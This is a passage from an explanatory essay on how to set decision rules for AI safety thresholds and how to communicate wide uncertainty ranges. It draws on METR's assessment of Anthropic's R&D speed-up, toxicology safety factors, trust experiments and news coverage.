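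A rule that requires action whenever the upper end of an interval passes a threshold is triggered almost automatically when evidence is thin. In the laboratory trial with 153 novices, slightly fewer people succeeded with AI than without it, but the upper end of the interval was a 2.62-fold increase. If the threshold had been a twofold increase, the rule would have required action.

The third option is to act when the probability of having crossed the threshold exceeds a stated level. The right level depends on the cost of each mistake. A false alarm means taking the precautions before they are needed, at a cost *F*. A miss means lacking them when they are needed, at a cost *M*. If *P* is the probability of having crossed, acting has an expected cost of (1 − *P*) × *F* and waiting has one of *P* × *M*. Acting is cheaper when

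*P* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the company should act once the probability reaches 10%. The other two rules are special cases of this one.

| Rule | Acts when the chance of having crossed exceeds | Makes sense if a miss costs |
|---|---|---|
| Median reaches the threshold | 50% | As much as a false alarm |
| Stated probability of 10% | 10% | 9 times as much |
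| Upper end of a 90% range reaches it | 5% | 19 times as much |
| Upper end of a 95% range reaches it | 2.5% | 39 times as much |

Someone who chooses the central estimate because it seems neutral is assuming that underestimating the risk is as bad as overestimating it. That assumption is hard to defend for most safety thresholds, because a company can usually relax a security measure it didn't need but can't undo the theft of a model.

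False alarms also do harm. Tighter security costs money and slows researchers down, and safeguards against misuse turn away biologists and security engineers with legitimate questions. If a developer keeps announcing crossings that turn out to be false, people may not take the next one seriously. The harm from a missed crossing, *M*, can also be smaller than "catastrophe" suggests. METR thought the risk from the July models was low even if they had crossed, because an early warning threshold is supposed to come before the danger. Missing a crossing at such a threshold mostly means losing time to prepare.

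The dispute over wording matters less under this rule. With the median rule, the three readings of Anthropic's threshold lead to different conclusions, because only the top row reaches 2x. With a trigger at 10%, all three require action, because even the reading least likely to have been met has a 12% chance of having been met. The wording would change the outcome only if a miss were less than about seven times as bad as a false alarm.

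Timing also affects which probability to use. Anthropic plans to have its precautions in place by the time it reaches the threshold. If better security takes nine months to build, the company needs to estimate the chance that it will have crossed the threshold by then. When progress is accelerating, that chance is higher than the chance that it has already crossed. Anthropic's listing documents partly account for this by referring to expected models as well as the current pace. A company can also split its response, starting the slow and cheap preparations at a 10% chance and leaving the most disruptive measures until 50%.

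Waiting for a decisive measurement may not work. METR had 11 weeks of access to data that almost nobody outside the company has seen, and it still would not have been surprised by a value of 1.3 or 3.

Whichever rule a developer chooses, it should publish it before the estimate is known, and let the analysts supply the probability without setting the level at which the company acts. On METR's November figures, an announcement under a 10% rule could read:

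> We estimate that our models are improving about twice as fast as in 2024 and 2025 (90% range: 1.3 to 3 times). There is roughly a 50% chance that we have crossed our threshold. Our policy requires action at 10%, so the required measures apply from today.

### Safety margins are assumed multipliers too

In many fields, engineers and regulators build a margin into the threshold instead of calculating probabilities. They divide the dangerous level by a fixed number and act when the estimate reaches the result. That number is also an assumed multiplier, and it can be as weakly supported as anything in the estimate.

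In the best-known example, from toxicology, Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh of the US Food and Drug Administration proposed in 1954 dividing the highest dose that doesn't harm animals by 100 to get a safe dose for people. Toxicologists later explained the 100 as a factor of ten for differences between animals and people, multiplied by another ten for differences among people. If the highest harmless dose in rats is 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, the limit for people is 0.5. Both tens are round numbers that nobody had measured for the particular chemical.

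The convention has lasted partly because data can replace the default factors. In 1993 the toxicologist Andrew Renwick proposed splitting each factor of ten into one part for how the body absorbs and clears a substance and another for how sensitive its tissues are. For differences between species, the parts were 4 and 2.5. A company with good measurements of one part can substitute them and keep the default for the other. Similarly, American pesticide law has since 1996 required an extra factor of ten to protect infants and children unless reliable data show that a different margin is safe, so anyone who wants a smaller margin has to produce the evidence.

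Multiplying safety margins, like multiplying the upper ends of ranges, gives a more cautious result than the individual margins suggest. Suppose two margins of ten are each the 95th percentile of an independent lognormal factor with a median of 3. Dividing by both, or by 100 in total, protects against about 99% of cases, while dividing by 49 would be enough for 95%. The extra caution may be welcome, but a regulator who believed the combined margin covered 95% of cases would underestimate how cautious its policy was.

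AI developers can't simply divide their thresholds by ten. A tenth of Anthropic's 2x threshold is 0.2x, a fifth of the pace before AI, so every company would have crossed it before using any AI. For a ratio, the margin has to apply to the part above 1. Anthropic's threshold means 100% more progress, so a margin of two would mean acting at 50% more, or 1.5x. thezvi notes that Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5x or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before he wrote about METR's assessment. A company with this margin would have acted by then.

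A margin can instead be based on the uncertainty of the estimate. METR's range extends a factor of 1.5 above its central value, and dividing the 2x threshold by 1.5 gives a trigger of 1.33x. This is equivalent to the upper-bound rule, so it implies that a miss is about 19 times as bad as a false alarm. A fixed margin is easier to apply and harder to manipulate, because an analyst can't avoid the trigger by publishing a narrower range. But the trigger stays at 1.33x even if the measurements improve, until someone revises the policy.

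The safety margin should appear only once, in the policy, with its size and purpose stated. If analysts give honest medians and ranges without adding private margins, the people who set the policy can decide how cautious to be, and can defend or change that decision openly.

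## How readers interpret wide ranges

An honest median and range can still mislead readers, because some skip the range and others treat its ends as hard limits. Experts often worry more that readers will see a wide range as a sign of incompetence, a worry psychologists have tested in large experiments.

### Ranges, caveats and trust

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments that compared ways of telling readers a number is uncertain. In one, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only the number. Others also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000 around an estimate of 1,484,000 unemployed people, or read that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower". Average trust in the number was 4.52 when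 it appeared alone, 4.31 with a range and 3.51 with the verbal caveat. The difference between the first two averages could be due to chance.

When van der Bles and colleagues pooled the four experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and a verbal caveat lowered it by 0.55. A randomly chosen reader of the bare number would therefore trust it more than a randomly chosen reader of the range about 54% of the time, and more than a randomly chosen reader of the caveat 65% of the time. Trust in the people who produced the number hardly changed with a range but fell by 0.21 standard deviations with a caveat.

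The team also ran a test with 1,531 readers on the BBC News website in October 2019. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to an unemployment rate of 3.9% made the rate seem slightly less certain but had no detectable effect on trust.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar comparison, made in spring 2020 with 10,519 people in 12 countries. Participants read that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 with COVID-19 need hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and adding a verbal caveat lowered it by 0.26. Only the caveat lowered trust in the source. However, Kerr and colleagues cite another COVID-19 study in which people expressed less trust in scientists after seeing forecast deaths as a range.

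Trust may have held steady because readers didn't take in the range. In a second study, Kerr and colleagues gave some people in the UK a forecast of 591 deaths a day and others the same forecast with a range of 371 to 1,081. The two groups rated the number as equally uncertain, although the top of the range was almost three times the bottom. Van der Bles and colleagues also found that doubling the width of a range made no detectable difference to how uncertain the number seemed. They suggest that people couldn't tell whether a range was wide or narrow without context. An author can supply that context with a phrase such as "the true number could be several times higher or lower".

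### Ranges as wide as tenfold

Most of the ranges in these experiments were far narrower than those in AI estimates.

| Experiment | People | Number and range | Top ÷ bottom | Effect of the range on trust in the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| van der Bles and colleagues, UK unemployment (one of three topics) | 1,122 | 1,484,000 (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) | 1.1 | None detected |
| The same team, fall in unemployment | 1,200 | 116,000 (17,000 to 215,000) | 12.6 | None detected |
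| The same team, net migration | 1,050 | 101,000 (68,000 to 132,000) | 1.9 | None detected |
| Kerr and colleagues, hospital care | 10,519 | 17% (10% to 34%) | 3.4 | Small fall |
| The same team, daily deaths (forecast version) | 2,309 | 591 (371 to 1,081) | 2.9 | None detected |

Only the fall in unemployment, 116,000 plus or minus 99,000, had a range wider than tenfold. The ratio is that large only because the bottom of the range is close to zero. The top is less than twice the central estimate, which isn't much like an AI estimate. The chatbot estimate, for example, is 200,000 people with a range of 30,000 to 1.3 million, so the top is more than six times the central estimate.

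That experiment also tested other ways of writing the same uncertainty. Trust fell when the text gave "±99,000" or left out the central estimate, but it did not fall detectably when the text gave the central estimate and both ends of the range. The difference between formats may be chance, since about 150 people saw each version, and "±" did not detectably lower trust in the migration experiment. The result is still a mild reason to write out both ends, which an author has to do anyway when a range is lopsided.

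We can't tell from these experiments whether a lopsided 40-fold range would reduce trust, which value inside it readers would consider most likely, or whether they would decide differently after seeing it. The estimates also came from official statisticians and scientists, and readers might be more suspicious of a company estimating the harm done by its own product. Kerr and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about a number from uncertainty about the evidence behind it, but they tested only the first, so their results don't show how people would react to "most of this range comes from an assumption".

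### Probability words

Replacing a wide range with a word such as "unlikely" hides the uncertainty without removing it. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues tested how laypeople in 24 countries and 17 languages understand the IPCC's terms. FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* reports that 27% of people interpreted the terms as intended. When the researchers also supplied the numerical probabilities, the share rose to 40%, still a minority.

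According to EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, people underestimate high probabilities and overestimate low ones. The probabilities of AI catastrophes are usually low, so readers will tend to overestimate them. For example, a reader who takes "exceptionally unlikely" to mean 5% when the estimate is 0.3% overestimates the risk by a factor of about 17.

Professionals disagree as well. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less, and one put it at 8 slopes in 100. Answers from people who use the forecasts ranged from below 10% to 100%. The low answers may reflect the fact that a 10% chance of triggering an avalanche is high by the field's standards. A biosecurity expert might call a 1% annual risk of an epidemic "high" for the same reason.

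Budescu (2016) advised the climate panel to let authors print a range beside each probability term and narrow it when the data allow, as in "Likely (65%–75%)". Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) point out in *Verbal probabilities* that authors often ignore such guidelines.

### Error bars, dots and log scales

*Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (2020) cites a warning by Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman that showing inferential uncertainty (uncertainty about an average) can mislead readers about a treatment's effect. Error bars around averages can make an effect look larger and more certain than it is for any one person.

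Suppose 400 people do a task with AI and score 53 on average, while 400 without it score 50. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 10, the 95% intervals for the two averages are 52 to 54 and 49 to 51, so their bars on a chart don't overlap. But most individual scores lie between 33 and 73 with AI and between 30 and 70 without it, and a random person with AI outscores a random person without it only 58% of the time. A chart of an uplift trial should therefore show the spread of individual results as well as the interval for the average.

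Readers have to guess what an unlabelled error bar covers. Belia, Fidler and colleagues reported in 2005 that even researchers misunderstand error bars.

The sharp endpoints of an interval can also encourage all-or-nothing thinking. *Can visualization alleviate dichotomous thinking?* (2020) studies how different displays affect the "cliff effect", in which people's confidence in a result drops abruptly once it just misses statistical significance. A reader who thinks this way would dismiss the cell-culture result in the trial with 153 novices, where P was 0.059, but would believe it if P were 0.049.

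A quantile dot plot avoids this edge by replacing the line with dots, for example 20 dots that each represent a 5% chance. *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, a study cited in *Why Authors Don't Visualize Uncertainty* (2019), found that such plots help people make transport decisions. For the chatbot, 14 of the 20 dots would lie above 100,000 people, four above 500,000 and one above a million. These counts are the same on an ordinary or log axis, so readers don't need to understand log scales to use them.

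That could matter a lot for AI estimates, which often need a log axis. The trust experiments presented ranges as text, so they don't show how people read a 43-fold range on a log axis. Until someone tests this, dots with printed values are a sensible choice, but their success with transport doesn't prove they would work for a range this wide.

### What people took METR's chart to mean

The best-known log-scale chart in AI is METR's plot of time horizons, the task lengths at which models succeed half the time. A New York Times article carried by The Indian Express describes it as an obsession among researchers and Wall Street investors, and quotes a Stanford researcher who said it had "escaped containment from the Silicon Valley AI community". One of the original study's main authors has published a list of common misreadings. Several appear in journalists' own writing or in their accounts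 of how others read the plot.

| What people took from the chart | What METR's researcher says |
|---|---|
| How long an AI agent can work before it gets stuck | The horizon is the human labour that AI can replace. AI usually finishes much faster. |
| The length of task that AI completes "reliably" | The success rate is 50%. Some tasks need 98% or more before anyone can delegate them. |
| AI gets "twice as good" every seven months | Doubling the horizon doesn't double how much work AI can automate. |
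| AI may soon replace whole departments | Horizons differ enormously by task. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. |
| Small leads over rival models matter | Caring whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best makes little sense. |

The top two entries on the left paraphrase the New York Times article, which also warned that the chart doesn't measure how many jobs AI can displace. Even a careful account like this one can lose a definition through a single word. "Twice as good" comes from a Sky News story on Coast FM, *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026). With a typical success curve, doubling a model's horizon raises its success rate on a task from 50% to about 60%, which few people would call twice as good.

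The same Sky story did explain the 50% success rate and the very wide interval around Claude Opus 4.6. But it then overstated the uncertainty by concluding that progress "could just as easily be slowing down". An interval from 5 to 66 hours allows for a slowdown, but it doesn't make one as likely as an acceleration. Readers can make this mistake with any wide range if they treat every value inside it as equally plausible.

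Timothy B. Lee handled the same estimate better in his newsletter. He gave the 12-hour figure, told readers where to find the interval and said that the chart had done much to create an impression of accelerating progress. METR's Joel Becker, who remembered the estimate as about 14.5 hours, had told him that adding or removing a single task could move it to 8 or 20. This explanation may be easier to grasp than a confidence interval because it shows why the number is fragile.

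Evidence about investors and company chiefs is weaker because it comes from one journalist's description of a mood. According to the New York Times article, executives made "radical shifts in strategy" because AI might replace entire departments, and AI companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars in hopes of keeping the curve rising. The article describes misreadings in circulation but doesn't show how many people hold them, or whether anyone would have invested differently after reading METR's list.

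Summaries of METR's other results also omit ranges. The New York Times article reports the second developer trial as a probable speed-up of about 20%, without mentioning the intervals that included a slowdown or METR's view that the data was unreliable.

### "Twice as fast" in the news

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic allows a clearer comparison because several outlets covered the same finding within days. METR published an overall estimate of about 2 and noted that 1.3 or 3 would be unsurprising. Its estimate from the benchmark index alone was 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8).

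AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) used the benchmark figure. The table compares these two accounts with four others.

| Account | Short version | How it conveyed the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| AP | "around twice as quickly" | Caveats in words, as ETV Bharat carried the story |
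| EconoTimes | "Accelerated 1.9-Fold" | "Substantial uncertainty" under the headline |
| Infobae | Advancing at double the speed | 1.3 to 3, and 1.5 to 2.8 |
| The Indian Express | "Pace of progress has doubled" | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Rodriguez | "AI is now building AI twice as fast" | 1.3 to 3 |
| thezvi | "on the order of a 2x speedup" | 1.3 to 3, and 1.5 to 2.8 |

None of the six put a range in the headline, but the two commentators and two of the news outlets gave numbers in the text. AP used unquantified caveats, the format that lowered trust most in the experiments. Its choice probably mattered most because other outlets republish its stories. Readers also can't tell from those caveats how different the possibilities are. At 1.3 times the old pace, Anthropic would need about 18 months to make as much progress as it used to make in two years, while at 3 times the old pace it would need 8 months.

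Even accounts that kept the numbers changed their meaning slightly. METR offered 1.3 and 3 as values that wouldn't surprise it. Rodriguez wrote that the speed-up could be "anywhere between" them, and thezvi labelled them "CI" (confidence interval). A reader could take 3 as a limit, or as the end of an interval with a stated probability, but METR gave neither a limit nor a probability. The Indian Express quoted only the narrower interval, which leaves out doubts about whether the index represents progress at all. METR could have prevented much of this by attaching a probability to its range.

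The short versions also dropped the condition "on well-specified tasks". In the heading, Rodriguez attributes the whole acceleration to AI, while METR attributed about 80% of it. Rodriguez gives both qualifications further down.

### What different readers need

Policymakers need to know whether their best option changes within the range. Requiring a chatbot to show a crisis hotline might be worthwhile even if only 30,000 people are affected. Funding a new clinical service might make sense only if more than 500,000 are affected, which has a 20% chance of being the case. Legislators may also be able to obtain evidence that others can't. Kelsey Piper suggested that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic for more information than METR's redacted report contains, and thezvi endorses the suggestion.

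A developer's decision-makers need the probability that the developer's threshold has been crossed, because each of them will infer a different probability if they get only a range. They can also see confidential inputs, so they should get the full assumption table instead of the public summary.

Journalists have room for a headline and a few sentences. It is most useful to give them a sentence they can copy, along with the most likely misreading and why it is wrong. The sentence "This is the task length at which the model fails half the time" would have prevented several errors about METR's chart. In the Nuffield Foundation's *Uncertainty about facts can be reported without damaging public trust in news*, Van der Bles complains that "estimated numbers with major uncertainties get reported as absolutes", which can leave people feeling misled.

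Most other readers want to know whether a number is large and whether it concerns them. For a chatbot with 10 million users, "about 1 user in 50, but possibly 1 in 300 or 1 in 8" is easier to picture than the corresponding totals. Stating a conclusion that holds across the whole range also helps, as when Rodriguez writes that AI is helping to build better AI whether progress is 1.4 or 2.5 times as fast.

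### Quoting only one end

People with an agenda can quote whichever end of a wide range suits them. The chatbot company's critics could write that "up to 1.3 million users" are in crisis each week, and its press office could answer that the number may be "as low as 30,000". Both would be quoting the report's figures accurately but leaving out its central estimate of 200,000. "Up to" also wrongly implies that 1.3 million is a maximum, when it is the top of a 90% range and the true number has a 5% chance of being higher.

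Van der Bles and colleagues cite research in which people's views on climate change or gun laws affected which values they thought likely within an ambiguous range. In their own migration experiment, people for and against immigration reacted to the uncertainty in the same way. The two findings are compatible because the migration experiment measured trust and perceived uncertainty, not which values people thought likely.

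A company can also be selective by reporting only whether its estimate is above or below a threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version reported only that the speed-up was less than 2. According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Anthropic also thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, which gives the public wording some support. Even so, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

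Authors can't stop selective quotation, but they can make it easier to spot by giving each end of a range its own probability, as in "Probably about 200,000, with a 5% chance of fewer than 30,000 and a 5% chance of more than 1.3 million." Anyone who quotes either end as a limit then contradicts the original sentence. Readers who see "up to" or "as little as" in a news story should look for the other end and the central estimate before drawing any conclusion.

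### Testing a figure on a few readers

An author can catch many of these problems in an afternoon by showing the draft to five to ten people like its intended readers. They should see it for only as long as they normally would, without any explanation, and then answer three questions in their own words:

1. What does this figure say?
2. What does it rule out?
3. What would you do, or do differently, because of it?

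For the chatbot sentence, a good answer to question 1 is "probably a couple of hundred thousand people showed signs of crisis that week, but it could be far fewer or far more". If someone answers that the chatbot harmed 200,000 people, the sentence needs a clearer definition. If someone answers question 2 with "it can't be more than 1.3 million", they took the range as a limit, and the author should state that there is a 5% chance the true number is above the range and a 5% chance it is below. The answer "it doesn't rule out anything" suggests that the range has made the figure seem useless. The author could then add an example of a claim the range does exclude, such as that only a few hundred people are affected.

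Question 3 shows whether the uncertainty matters to the reader's decision. If an official would fund the same service at 30,000 people and at 1.3 million, the report can be brief about the range. If the decision changes at 500,000, the report should give the probability of exceeding that number. For a chart with a log axis, it also helps to ask how many times larger the top of the range is than the bottom. Someone who answers "about twice" when the true ratio is 43 has judged by distance on the page instead of reading the labels.

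A small test is good at finding common misreadings. If 30% of readers would make a particular mistake, there is a 94% chance that at least one of eight testers will make it. If only 10% would, the chance falls to 57%. A test this small can't measure how common a mistake is or show that one wording is better than another. Reliably detecting a drop from 30% to 15% would take about 120 people for each version, which may be worth the cost for a number that an AI company publishes every quarter.

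The testers shouldn't be colleagues who worked on the estimate, because those colleagues know what the sentence is supposed to mean and so are the least likely to misread it.
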